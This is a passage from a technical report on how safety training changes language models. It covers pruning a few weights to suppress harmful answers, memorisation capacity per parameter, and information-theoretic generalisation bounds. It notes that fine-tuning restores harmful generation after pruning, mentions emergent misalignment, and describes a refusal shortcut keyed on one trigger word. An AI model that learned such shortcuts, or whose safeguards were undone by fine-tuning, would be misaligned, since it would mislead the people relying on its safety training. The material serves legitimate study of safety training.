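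Post-training can also affect compression in ways unrelated to safety. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) found in *Information Capacity* that post-trained models predict ordinary text less well than their base versions. For the 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS, their figures imply that the bits needed to encode each token rose from 2.6 to about 3.2. They attribute the largest declines in prediction to advanced reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach skills such as reasoning and tool use. A developer therefore could not use such a rise to measure how far safety training had moved a model from its pre-training data. This effect does not explain why programs of compressed text became shorter after post-training in the task-complexity experiments, because it should have made them longer.

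### Harmful generation in fewer weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found signs that safety training changes a model's mechanism for writing harmful answers, which it should not do if it were only a thin layer over pre-training. They multiplied each weight's value by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers to estimate how much worse the model would be at writing those answers if that weight were zero. They then set the highest-ranking weights to zero, except those that were also important for harmless tasks.

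Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless questions about finance. Weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also contributed to others, such as hate speech.

Orgad and colleagues could remove harmful answers from safety-trained models with less loss of general ability than from base models. They tracked this separation between harmful answers and general ability through successive versions of OLMo3 7B. When they disabled refusals, the separation mostly disappeared in versions from before preference training but remained from preference training onwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, did not show it. The OLMo3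 versions differ in both the kind and the total amount of training, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the two effects.

They call the change "mechanistic compression", but they measure it in weights rather than bits. Specifying which 40,000 weights to remove out of 8 billion takes about 760,000 bits, or 95 kilobytes. This figure is an upper bound on the complexity of suppressing harmful answers to that degree in that model, and a shorter program may exist.

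Compression into fewer weights also does not make a model robust. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so they had kept much of the underlying knowledge. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, concluded that the compression explains emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful topic makes a model misbehave broadly. In the later version, removing the weights for harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, but removing a different set did.

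### How much the weights can memorise

A model can also overfit its safety training by memorising the examples. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings using the trained model, and counted the reduction as memorised.

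As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method with random labels and a different family of models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

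Ordinary text contains patterns, so a model can predict it without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model trained on much more data, and count as memorised only the bits that the model saves beyond what the reference can predict. A correct answer to a sum, for example, doesn't count if the reference model can work it out too. The same comparison could help separate a model's record of particular safety examples from a general rule about harm, provided the reference model had learned such a rule.

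*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies similar measurements to the adapters developers often use for fine-tuning. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, so one with 40 million parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training data as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. If this also holds for safety training, a model would memorise fewer of the training examples with reinforcement learning, but it could still learn a shortcut, because a shortcut takes very few bits.

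### A guarantee against overfitting

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that weights which hold little information about the training data cannot overfit much. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. For n independent training examples and a loss between 0 and 1,

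average gap ≤ √[ I(training data; weights) / 2n ]

with the information in nats. The average is over possible training sets and any randomness in training.

The result follows from the Donsker–Varadhan bound. A true pair here is a training set and the weights it produced, and a shuffled pair is the same weights and a fresh dataset. Give each pair a score of −λ times the weights' average loss on the dataset. The average score is then higher for true pairs than for shuffled ones by λ × gap. The loss on a fresh dataset is an average over n independent examples, so it varies little, and its variation costs at most λ²/8n. This gives

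I ≥ λ × gap − λ²/8n

for any positive λ. The best choice is λ = 4n × gap, which gives I ≥ 2n × gap². Solving for the gap gives the bound.

With 10,000 examples and 200 nats of information, the average gap is at most √(200/20,000), or 0.1. If the weights instead held 80 million bits about the data, as the adapter could, the bound would be 53, which is useless because a loss between 0 and 1 can't have a gap above 1. The bound only helps if the weights hold fewer than 2.9 bits per training example, far too few to record an ordinary sentence.

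Capacity is an upper limit, and a particular training run may store much less. The actual amount is hard to measure because it depends on how the weights would vary across training sets, and a developer usually has only one. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that this amount becomes infinite when training is deterministic and both the data and the weights are continuous. A small average gap also doesn't rule out a large gap in an individual run. With the same 200 nats and 10,000 examples, a theorem in *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) limits the chance of a gap above 0.3 to 16%, but gives no useful limit for a gap above 0.1.

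A model can store a lot of information about its training data without overfitting. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) studies stochastic convex optimisation, a simple setting where standard methods such as stochastic gradient descent provably learn well. One of its problems amounts to estimating the average of random vectors, and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Yet any method that learns well from that many examples must, for some data, store information that grows with the dimension, so the information-theoretic bound becomes useless while the real generalisation gap stays small. Adding noise to the weights doesn't help, because enough noise to erase the information also ruins the solution. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent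 Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) proves that several refined versions of the bound also fail to explain how well gradient descent learns in this setting.

Even a useful bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. Suppose a training procedure picks one word out of 50,000 and produces a model that refuses whenever the word appears. The choice can carry at most ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, of information about the training data, so with 10,000 examples the average gap between training error and error on new examples is at most 0.023. If the procedure picks "bomb" and the model is wrong on 5% of the training prompts, its expected error on new prompts from that source is at most about 7.3%, but it would be wrong on 95% of the reversed prompts in the trigger-word example.
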